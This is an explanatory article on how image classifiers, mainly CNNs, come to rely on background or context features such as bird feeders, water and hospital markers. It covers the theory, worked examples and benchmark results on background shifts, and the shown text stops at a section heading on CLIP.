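# Detecting CNN units that encode background or context instead of the target object

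## What does it mean for a CNN unit to encode the background?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image-processing model that learns visual patterns from labelled examples. The label on a training photograph names what the picture contains ("hummingbird") but not where in the picture the bird is, so the network can pick up anything that tends to appear in hummingbird photographs. Bird feeders, for instance. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a feeder visible in about 15% of its hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%. They then went looking for photographs of feeders with no hummingbird, and found plenty that four different ImageNet classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". A couple of these showed bees sitting on the feeder. "Bee" is itself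 an ImageNet class, and the classifiers still answered hummingbird. (The researchers kept only photographs that fooled the models, so the collection proves that the failure exists and gives no idea of how often it happens.)

Something inside those networks responds to feeders and adds to the hummingbird score.

### From a pattern in the image to a class score

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of learned numbers. The network slides each filter across the input, and at each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products. The result is large wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. The grid of results, usually with negative values set to zero, is the activation map. A unit is either one channel of a convolutional layer, meaning one filter's output, or one neuron of a later layer. Filters in the first layer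 take pixels as input and tend to pick out edges and colours. Filters in deeper layers take the earlier maps as input, so they can respond to feathers or red plastic.

Each value in an activation map depends on its receptive field, which *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes as the input region that produces the feature. In deep networks, this region can be larger than the image. The software library *receptive field* lists a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN whose usual input is only 224 pixels wide, so a value in the last map can in theory depend on the whole photograph. In practice, the middle of the field has much more influence than the edges. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that influence follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical area. But a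 high value at the bird's position can still depend partly on what surrounds the bird, which makes it harder to identify background units by where they fire.

Near the end, many CNNs average each map of the last convolutional layer over all positions, so that every unit leaves a single number. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) builds on this design, in which the output layer works only from the averages. These averages are the activations of the penultimate-layer neurons, 2,048 of them in ResNet-50. For each class the network has one learned weight per neuron. The class's raw score, its logit, is

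$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

where $\phi_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on image $x$, $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects neuron $j$ to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant for the class. The class with the highest logit wins.

Because the logit is a plain sum, we can see what each neuron contributed. In an invented example, a network has three penultimate-layer neurons, which respond to hummingbird feathers, feeders and striped insect bodies, respectively. The hummingbird weights are 1.5, 1.0 and −0.5, the bee weights are −0.5, 0.1 and 1.2, and the constants are zero.

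| Photograph | Activations (feathers, feeder, stripes) | Hummingbird logit | Bee logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird at a feeder | 2, 3, 0 | 3.0 + 3.0 + 0 = 6.0 | −1.0 + 0.3 + 0 = −0.7 |
| Hummingbird on a twig | 2, 0, 0 | 3.0 + 0 + 0 = 3.0 | −1.0 + 0 + 0 = −1.0 |
| Bee on a feeder | 0, 3, 1 | 0 + 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 + 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 |

The network classifies both hummingbirds correctly. In the top row, the feeder supplies half the score, which you can't tell from the predicted label alone. The network misclassifies the bee as a hummingbird because the feeder's 3.0 far outweighs everything else.

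Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, use this sum to derive a measure of how much a neuron matters to a class. They multiply the neuron's mean activation over the images that the network assigns to the class by the class weight. Because it uses an average, this measure can understate the importance of a neuron that fires in only some of the images. If the feeder neuron fires at 3 in 15% of those images and stays at zero in the rest, its mean contribution is 0.45, while feathers contribute about 3.0. The feeder neuron looks minor by this measure, even though it decides the network's prediction for the bee photograph.

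### Core, spurious and harmful features

Singla and Feizi define core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. For the class "hummingbird", the beak is a core feature and the feeder is a spurious one.

Neuhaus and colleagues separate three steps. Let $C$ be the set of images that contain a hummingbird and $S$ the set of images that contain a feeder. The feeder is a correlated feature if it often appears with hummingbirds but also appears without them, so that both the overlap of $C$ and $S$ and the part of $S$ outside $C$ contain images. This is a property of the images and doesn't depend on any network. The feature becomes spurious when a classifier learns to use it as a sign of the class. It becomes harmful when the feeder alone, with no hummingbird present, is enough to make the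 classifier answer "hummingbird".

Under this stricter definition, a co-occurring object isn't spurious if the network doesn't use it. This definition is better for studying units because it separates what the photographs contain from what the network does with them.

Spurious features can do harm in two ways. One is what Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious class extension, where the classifier assigns a class to images that don't belong to it, such as labeling an empty feeder a hummingbird. The other is a spurious shared feature, which appears in images of two classes but more often in one of them. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains as fireboats. The bee on the feeder partly fits both, because feeders extend the hummingbird class and also have flower-shaped parts, a feature that hummingbird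 and bee photographs share.

A spurious feature can be on the object itself rather than in the background. On the same account, graffiti is spurious for "freight car", even though it is painted on the car and falls inside any outline of it. So "background unit" is shorthand for a slightly wider group of units, those that respond to any sort of context.

These examples come from models from 2022 and earlier, but the pattern has persisted. *UNBOX* (2026) reports that water, waves or marine animals alone often trigger ResNet-50's "snorkel" class. The pattern is also not limited to convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced spurious features for seven ImageNet classes in vision transformers, a newer family of image models, and its leading example is again graffiti and freight cars.

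### Responding, relying and failing

"This unit encodes the background" can mean at least three things: that the unit responds to background, that the network relies on the unit for its answer, or that this reliance produces wrong answers. People easily move from one claim to the next, but each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a unit responds to the background, because trained networks carry a lot of information that their task doesn't require. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained two CNNs, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, to classify by just one of the three. They then froze each network and trained a linear decoder to recover the other two properties from its upper layers. Training had partly suppressed these irrelevant properties, but the decoder still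 recovered them at better than the chance rate of one in seven. Even an untrained AlexNet carried such information. On images of large letters built out of small ones, a decoder could identify either letter from the last convolutional layer with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. Finding information about water or grass in a trained network is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't prove that the network uses that information as a shortcut.

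*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a decoder may recover a property $M$ from a classifier's internal representation even though the classifier's predictions do not depend on $M$. In symbols, $P(\hat{y} \mid do(M = a))$ is the same for every value $a$, where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $do(M = a)$ means that an intervention sets $M$ to $a$. To test this in the feeder case, one adds or removes the feeder, leaves the bird unchanged, and checks whether the prediction changes. In the invented network, the feeder neuron can affect the prediction only if its last-layer weights differ between classes. If its weight were zero for every class, it would still fire at every feeder, but no logit would change. If its weight were 1.0 for every class, all the logits would rise by the same amount and their order would not change.

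In the studies that have checked, how strongly a unit prefers something is also a poor guide to how much the network relies on it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared units' selectivity for particular classes with how much the network's error grew when each unit was switched off. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the correlation for whole activation maps was −0.428, so the more selective maps mattered somewhat less. The study measured preference for a class rather than a background, so the result applies here only by analogy. It is also contested. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes earlier studies with conflicting results, including one in which switching units off cumulatively suggested that selectivity helps. One possible reason is redundancy. If two units both respond to feeders, removing either may change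 very little, and a researcher who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that the network ignores feeders.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude from decades of similar problems in neuroscience, and from research on artificial networks, that knowing what a unit is selective for does not establish what it contributes causally, or vice versa. They add that even a successful ablation does not establish what the unit was doing, because the rest of the network may adjust when a part is removed.

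A network that relies on the background can still be correct. In the top row of the table, the invented network gets half its score from the feeder, and its answer is right. Showing that this reliance causes harm requires images that break the usual pairing of object and background.

### One neuron, opposite labels

Whether a unit is spurious depends on the class it is used to predict, as well as on what it responds to. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) had human annotators label neurons as core or spurious. One neuron that appears to respond to mountains is spurious for Alpine ibex, ski and marmot, but core for mountains, valley and volcano.

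So a neuron should be labeled as background only with respect to a particular class. Deleting the mountain neuron to improve ibex classification might well harm volcano classification. The mountain neuron is not unusual. ResNet-50 has only 2,048 penultimate-layer neurons for 1,000 classes, and Neuhaus and colleagues point out that annotators have marked some neurons as core or spurious for several classes whose images look quite different.

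### When the context is good evidence

Nothing so far shows that a network should ignore context. Singla and colleagues give the example of a lit match. The flame counts as spurious because it isn't part of the matchstick. But when glare hides the stick, or most of it is outside the frame, the flame is the best evidence that a matchstick is there. In one of their images, the network gets the right answer because of the flame neuron. In another, something like a cloudy sky makes the network mistake a fireboat for an airship.

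They also tried to count how often context helps. For each of 324 classes with at least one core and one spurious neuron, they compared images that the network wrongly put in the class with images it rightly put there. In 84 classes, the wrong images had higher spurious activations and lower core activations, which suggests that context was causing the mistakes. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and context seemed to make up for misleading core features. Context therefore seemed to do harm much more often than it helped, but the comparison used average activations in a single adversarially robust ResNet-50 (a network trained to resist small worst-case pixel changes) and involved no interventions. The researchers warn that removing spurious features completely may have unintended consequences.

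Part of the difficulty is that researchers don't agree on what makes a correlation spurious. In statistics the word means non-causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 12 used it that way. The rest judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data (126 papers), is relevant to the task (104), causes harm (80), or is one a human would use (53), with some papers counted more than once. The correlation with the flame is spurious by the relevance criterion if the task is to recognise sticks, and by the generalisation criterion if the new data includes candles.

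Bell and Wang also show that a non-causal correlation can be useful for prediction. The brightness of the night and the height of the tide both follow the phase of the moon, so one could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness, even though neither causes the other. They argue that calling the background irrelevant is a judgement about the task, which can't be made from the pixels alone. Their example is an ImageNet photograph of an angler posing with a tench. ImageNet has a class for the fish but none for the angler, so the person becomes background, even though the photographer was presumably most interested in them.

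This seems right, and it's a reason to use "spurious" modestly, to mean that a feature lies outside the object and the network uses it anyway. Whether that use is a mistake depends on where the classifier will work and the consequences of its errors.

### Bias in a dataset and bias in a network

One more term causes confusion. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, use "representation bias" for a property of a dataset. They study video collections for recognising actions, where "playing piano" may be the only class that contains a piano, and where a basketball court is enough to tell a dunk from someone juggling a football. Their measure is

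$$B(D, \phi) = \log \frac{M(D, \phi)}{M_{\text{rnd}}}$$

where $M(D, \phi)$ is the best performance that any algorithm can reach on dataset $D$ using only the kind of information $\phi$, such as still frames, and $M_{\text{rnd}}$ is the performance of random guessing. A value of zero means that this kind of information is no help at all. On UCF101, a set of 101 action classes, a network that looked at three still frames per video reached 85.1%, where guessing would get about 1%. One can evidently do very well at "action recognition" on that dataset without looking at much action. Li and colleagues see nothing intrinsically wrong with this, as long as nobody concludes that recognising actions is just recognising objects.

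When discussing units, a biased representation means a trained network's internal encoding of a class or attribute, built from features that merely co-occur with it. Such a representation is related to bias in the dataset, since a network can hardly learn to use feeders from photographs that contain none. But a high bias score for a dataset shows only that a shortcut is available. To find out whether a particular network uses it, one has to look inside the network or test how it behaves.

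## Why do CNNs learn background features, and why can test accuracy hide them?

Some objects tend to be photographed against particular backgrounds, such as cows on grass. If most cows in the training set are on grass, detecting grass is a fairly good way to detect cows. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this kind of rule a shortcut, because it does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They describe classifiers that seem to recognise cows well until the cow is on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

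The pairing can also come from how the images were collected. They also describe a network that learned to detect pneumonia in X-rays largely by identifying which hospital each scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible in the image. This worked reasonably well because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, but it failed on scans from new hospitals.

Labels do little to prevent a CNN from learning background features, because they don't show where the object is, and standard training only reduces the average error in predicting the labels. A filter that responds to grass and one that responds to a cow's head both reduce that error, so training can strengthen both.

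A boat classifier may rely on the water below the boat, since boats are nearly always on water. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) suggest including many photographs of rivers, lakes and seas without boats, so that water stops predicting the label. But any collection can hold only a tiny sample of the things that aren't boats. They trained a car detector on each of six image collections, then tested it on cars from its own collection mixed with non-car images from all six. For three of the collections, performance fell by 16% to 20%. These detectors predate modern CNNs, but the problem comes from the images, so it can affect CNNs too.

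### Why an ordinary test doesn't notice

The usual way to test a classifier is to split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set. If the boats in the training set are on water, the boats in the test set will be too.

Geirhos and colleagues show the consequence with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. One can therefore tell them apart by shape, by counting white pixels or by location, and no test on similar images can reveal which of these rules a network has learned. A small, fully connected network learned location. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance. (The design of a CNN rules out this particular shortcut, but it doesn't rule out using grass.)

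Psychologists ran into the same problem with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany by tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Hans was watching the questioner's posture and face, which tensed as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when he reached it. Hans's trainer didn't know he was giving these cues.

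Machine learning researchers use the term "Clever Hans effect", borrowed from the horse, when a model gets the right answers from a cue that its designers didn't intend. Testing such a model on more images with the usual backgrounds would only produce more right answers, just as more of Hans's usual exhibitions would have.

### A worked example with two cues

The following numbers are an invented illustration. Suppose a model has to separate waterbirds ($y = +1$) from landbirds ($y = -1$), which are equally common. It receives two numbers per image, an object cue $x_o$ and a background cue $x_b$:

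$$x_o = y + \varepsilon_o, \qquad x_b = a\,y + \varepsilon_b$$

Here $a$ is $+1$ in 95% of images, where the background matches the bird, and $-1$ in the other 5%. The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The object noise has variance 1, because birds vary in pose and may be half hidden, while the background noise has variance 0.1, because water is easy to see.

The model computes the score $w_o x_o + w_b x_b$ and predicts "waterbird" if it is positive. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the score and $y$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

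$$w_o\,E[x_o^2] + w_b\,E[x_o x_b] = E[x_o y]$$
$$w_o\,E[x_o x_b] + w_b\,E[x_b^2] = E[x_b y]$$

The averages follow from the set-up. $E[x_o^2] = 1 + 1 = 2$ and $E[x_b^2] = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1$. The average of $a$ is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, so $E[x_o x_b]$ and $E[x_b y]$ are both 0.9, and $E[x_o y] = 1$. The equations become

$$2w_o + 0.9w_b = 1, \qquad 0.9w_o + 1.1w_b = 0.9$$

with the solution $w_o = 0.29/1.39 \approx 0.21$ and $w_b = 0.90/1.39 \approx 0.65$. The background gets about three times the weight of the bird.

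For a waterbird on water, the score averages $0.21 + 0.65 = 0.86$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.21^2 \times 1 + 0.65^2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.29$. The average is therefore 2.9 standard deviations above zero, and the model classifies 99.8% of these images correctly. For a waterbird on land, the average is $0.21 - 0.65 = -0.44$, which is 1.5 standard deviations below zero, and the model classifies only 7% correctly. The figures for landbirds are the same by symmetry. A model that used only the object cue would classify 84% of images correctly on any background.

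| Test images | Model with both cues | Object cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 95%, as in training | 95% | 84% |
| Background independent of the label | 53% | 84% |
| Background always reversed | 7% | 84% |

Someone choosing between these models by the first row would pick the one that misclassifies 93% of waterbirds on land. The object-only model is the better choice when fewer than about 83% of the test images have a matching background.

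The fitting worked correctly, because in this training set the background predicts the label better than the bird does. The background alone gives 94.9% accuracy, and adding the bird raises that by about a quarter of a percentage point. Even the best possible rule for this distribution, which is nonlinear, would classify only about 32% of the reversed images correctly. If the backgrounds in training were independent of the label, least squares would give the background a weight of exactly zero.

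*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) reports a very similar simulation with a somewhat less noisy object cue and a model that estimates class probabilities. The model's average accuracy on the training data was 95.4%, but its worst-group accuracy (on the combination of class and background where it did worst) was 66.2%.

Without noise in the object cue, least squares would give the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a more general version for high-dimensional data. If the label depends only on the core feature, apart from random noise, and the model's input includes that feature in full, ordinary linear regression on average does not learn to rely on the spurious feature.

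But practitioners often add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, because it tends to improve predictions on new data. This penalty makes the model rely on the spurious feature again. Under the paper's assumptions, the penalty strength that gives the lowest error on test data from the training distribution always falls in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature and a slightly stronger penalty would increase that reliance. So tuning a model on a biased test set can make it depend more on the background.

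### When the easier cue beats the better one

The example uses a linear model that receives only two ready-made cues, whereas a CNN has to build its features from pixels, and a photograph contains many cues. The model in the example relied on the background because the background predicted the label better, but a real network can rely more on a less predictive cue if that cue is easier to learn.

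In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the clearest demonstration of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. They made images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car in one class and a one with a truck in the other. Four CNN architectures, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random did not change their predictions, although one of these architectures, when trained on the photographs alone, could separate cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

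In a further experiment on synthetic data, small, fully connected networks could use one simple cue that allowed at most 95% accuracy or many complex cues that each allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple cue and got about 95% on the test set. When the researchers scrambled that cue, accuracy fell to 50%. The networks could learn the complex cues, and reached 100% when the simple one was absent. Relying on the simple cue therefore lowered even the ordinary test score, but a score of 95% would hardly suggest a problem.

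These cases are extreme by design. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on semi-synthetic images because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". The two features are obvious in a stacked image but not in a photograph of a cow, so it would be rash to conclude that a CNN trained on photographs ignores the cow completely.

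In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They compared trained models with the statistically best classifier, which would also make some use of a shortcut. Linear models behaved much like this classifier, but one hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to bias a model towards the more available feature, and greater depth increased the bias.

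They also have a theoretical result for a simplified two-layer network with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Suppose feature $i$ has availability $a_i$ and separates the classes by an amount that grows with $\mu_i$. Then the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

A feature that is three times as available can therefore outweigh one with twice the separation. The derivation relies on several approximations, but it fits the experimental results.

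Size may be what makes backgrounds so available to a CNN, since they usually cover more pixels than objects do. Hermann and colleagues generated images containing a circle and a square, in which each shape's colour was a clue to the class. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable clue. When they trained the same architecture on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, it relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Shrinking the background, removing patches of it or taking away its colour each improved accuracy on birds in atypical settings, such as waterbirds on land.

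Availability isn't fully separate from predictivity, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns late, after another shortcut.

Other parts of the training procedure also encourage reliance on the background. Geirhos and colleagues note that the most common loss function for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that enlarging a model well past the point where it fits every training example can increase errors on minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, even as average error falls. The size of the majority group and how clean the spurious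 signal was drove this effect, and they correspond to the 95% and the 0.1 in the worked example.

### Testing on someone else's photographs

If a test set shares the training set's bias, an obvious response is to test on a different collection. Torralba and Efros did this with six collections that were all supposed to represent the same visual world. Car classifiers had an average precision (a score that rewards ranking cars above everything else) of 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others.

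They name four causes:

- **Selection bias:** a collection favours certain kinds of images, such as street scenes.
- **Capture bias:** photographers take similar pictures of the same thing. An image search for "mug" returned mostly mugs with the handle on the right.
- **Label bias:** different people give the same thing different names.
- **Negative set bias:** a collection's examples of everything else are unrepresentative, as with the missing boatless lakes.

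They also trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Even on tightly cropped cars from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so the collections differed in more than their backgrounds.

Dataset bias persisted with CNNs. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, found that features from an early CNN distinguished image collections better than older features had. With these CNN features, a cow classifier trained on one collection lost 78% of its average precision on three others. When the researchers kept the non-cow images from the original collection and changed only the cows, the loss was 41%. So a large part of what looked like a failure to recognise new cows came from unfamiliar non-cow images.

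Much larger datasets haven't solved dataset bias either. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the guessing game with three huge sets of internet images. A modern CNN identified the correct dataset 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, and a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, they randomly drew several fake "datasets" from a single real one, and networks could not learn to tell these apart once the samples were large. The real datasets must therefore differ systematically. The accuracy figures don't show whether backgrounds are part of the difference, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) followed up by trying to identify the differences. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) still describes dataset bias as a significant challenge.

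Testing on a new image collection also exposes a background feature only if the backgrounds differ from those in the training images. Cows stand on grass in almost everyone's photographs, so a classifier could score well on a new collection and still depend on the grass.

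## How much do image classifiers lose when the background changes?

Testing whether a cow classifier needs grass in the image requires pictures of cows without grass. Researchers can paste cut-out cows onto other backgrounds or find rare photographs of cows in places like beaches. Both methods measure how much the whole network's predictions depend on the background, but they do not identify which units are responsible.

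### Cutting and pasting ImageNet

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They built a dataset called ImageNet-9 by merging 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish). Many ImageNet photographs come with a box around the object, and the researchers used a standard algorithm, GrabCut, to trace the object's outline. They then removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. To make images of the background alone, they deleted the whole box and filled the hole with copies of a strip from elsewhere in the picture. They avoided neural networks that fill holes realistically, because such a network might have learned to fill a hole on a flower with an insect.

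They pasted each object onto a new background in several ways. In the Mixed-Same images, the background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a fish may end up in another fish's water. In the Mixed-Rand images, it comes from a class chosen at random. The background gap is the difference between the two:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

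It might seem more natural to compare Mixed-Rand with the untouched photographs. But pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can confuse a network whatever the new background is. Both kinds of mixed image have these flaws, so the subtraction should remove most of their effect. The results for ResNet-50 show how much this matters:

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only | Trained on a quarter as many images of the nine classes |
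|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% | 73.8% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% | 53.6% |
| Background gap (points) | 6.0 | 14.3 | 20.2 |

The ImageNet-trained network's accuracy falls 20 points when random backgrounds replace the original ones. It falls 14 points when the new backgrounds come from the right class, which leaves 6 points for the effect of changing the background's class. Without the same-class control, this effect would appear more than three times as large.

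Xiao and colleagues found a gap of 6 to 14 points across five ImageNet-trained models and 13 to 22 points across five models trained only on the nine classes. They suspected that finer classes force a network to rely on the object, since two breeds of dog appear in much the same places. Training on finer classes shrank the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes had no noticeable effect. They left the rest of the difference between the two groups of models as an open question.

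For 87.5% of the objects in the study, the researchers found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. One background, taken from an insect photograph, made the classifier label 52% of the other objects "insect". These figures come from a search for the worst case, so they don't measure how often a classifier would fail on backgrounds it is likely to be given.

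The other figure is that a classifier needs the background for about 35% of images, meaning it classifies the full photograph correctly but gets the same object wrong on a random background. This figure comes from the weakest of the three classifiers, in the last column of the table. Its accuracy falls by 32 points between Original and Mixed-Rand, and 12 of those points are lost even when the new background comes from the right class, so pasting itself probably caused some of the errors in the 35%. In about 3% of images, the classifier recognised the object only after its original, misleading background was removed.

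Backgrounds carry useful information for classification. Models trained only on images of backgrounds classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

Across the architectures in the study, models with higher accuracy on ImageNet also had higher accuracy on every version of ImageNet-9, including the background-only one. But their accuracy on the mixed images rose faster, and the background gap tended to shrink. The trend wasn't perfectly regular, since ResNet-50 had the smallest gap of the ImageNet-trained models and two more accurate ones had gaps of 7.8 and 8.7 points.

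### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

ImageNet-9 tests networks trained on ordinary photographs, whose biases nobody controlled. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) built a bias into the training set by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. Their dataset, Waterbirds, has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. For each kind of bird, the background matches in 95% of images, as in the worked example above.

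Each combination of bird $y$ and background $b$ is a group (the word has nothing to do with groups of people here). In symbols, worst-group accuracy is

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{y,\,b}\; P(\hat{y} = y \mid y, b)$$

With standard training, ResNet-50 reached an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average weights the four groups by their share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that set, so errors on them can lower the average by at most 1.2 percentage points. Several methods designed to reduce reliance on the background have since raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy to around 90%.

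Waterbirds can also test models that never trained on it. CLIP models learn from web images and their captions. To classify a photograph, they compare it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and pick the closest match. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that a CLIP model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. The model recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. It had not trained on the 95% pairing, so it must have learned its associations between birds and backgrounds from the web.

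Larger CLIP models do better. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) report worst-group accuracies of 72.9% for a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 and 83.6% for a large one built on a vision transformer. These rose to 92.5% and 96.0% when they cut out the bird, enlarged it and put it on plain grey. To find the bird, they chose the image region that gave the correct label the highest probability. A deployed system doesn't have the correct label, so the higher accuracies show what ideal cropping might achieve.

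Pairings of object and background that nobody deliberately built into a training set can be just as damaging. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) describes a task in which CLIP has to tell spiders from crabs. Its accuracy on spiders with a beach background was about 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### New places and new hospitals

Camera traps photograph passing animals from a fixed spot, so every picture from one camera has nearly the same background. If coyotes pass one camera more often than the others, the bushes in front of it predict coyotes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained networks on some locations and tested them on others. According to Xiao and colleagues' summary, accuracy dropped significantly. A new location also changes the lighting, distance and angle, so one can't attribute the whole drop to the background.

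Moving to a new hospital can also reduce a classifier's performance, and the stakes are higher. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the source of the pneumonia network described earlier, used about 158,000 X-rays from three American institutions. A CNN trained on two of them achieved an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two, but 0.815 on X-rays from the third. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) Networks could also identify which of the first two hospital systems an X-ray came from in more than 99.9% of cases.

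That alone wouldn't prove that the pneumonia model used the hospital as a clue, so the researchers varied how useful the clue was by resampling the training data so that the two hospital systems differed only in how common pneumonia was. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well at the third institution as on data from those two systems. When one system had ten times the rate of the other, the model did better on data from those two systems but not at the third institution. I find this the most persuasive part of the study because a general difference between old and new X-rays can't explain it.

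DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately. The networks' developers had typically taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease. The networks relied on these differences and failed at new hospitals. The researchers warn that a shortcut may also work at a new hospital, just as grass would still predict cows in a new collection of photographs.

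The clue can also be invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. They recompressed ImageNet images so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, then trained ResNet-50 on them. As they strengthened the correlation between class and setting, accuracy rose on test images with the same settings and fell on the original ones. This correlation is weak in the real ImageNet (0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). Still, such a trace can cover the object as well as its surroundings, so pasting the object onto a new background won't necessarily remove it.

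### ImageNet classifiers in 2026

Most of these results come from old networks. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers, including CNNs, vision transformers and hybrids, with ImageNet accuracies from 63% to 89%. Li cut eight kinds of object out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the hardest way of giving each object a different background, then tested this pairing on the other half with new photographs.

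Average accuracy across 14 classifiers fell from 50.3% on random pairings of objects and backgrounds to 43.7% on the hardest pairing, and all 14 lost accuracy. This 6.6-point drop isn't comparable with the ImageNet-9 background gap, which measures the drop to random pairings rather than from them.

The average also hides large differences between objects:

| Object and background | Loss compared with random backgrounds (points) |
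|---|---|
| Airplane on building | 22.9 |
| Truck on sea | 13.9 |
| Bus on concrete wall | 6.9 |
| Cat on grass | 6.4 |
| Horse on snow | 2.6 |
| Dog on sky | 1.3 |
| Train on trees | 0.2 |
| Car on clouds | −1.8 |

The classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy lost the most, which fits the trend Xiao and colleagues saw six years earlier. Only five classifiers were trained on other images in addition to the standard ImageNet set, but they lost less than the others (4.6 points against 7.2).

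Models with different designs seem to lose the most accuracy on similar classes, presumably because their training images contain the same misleading patterns. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and measured how much accuracy each one lost on each class when the usual spurious cues were missing. The average correlation between two models' losses was 0.69.

### CLIP and the choice of test images

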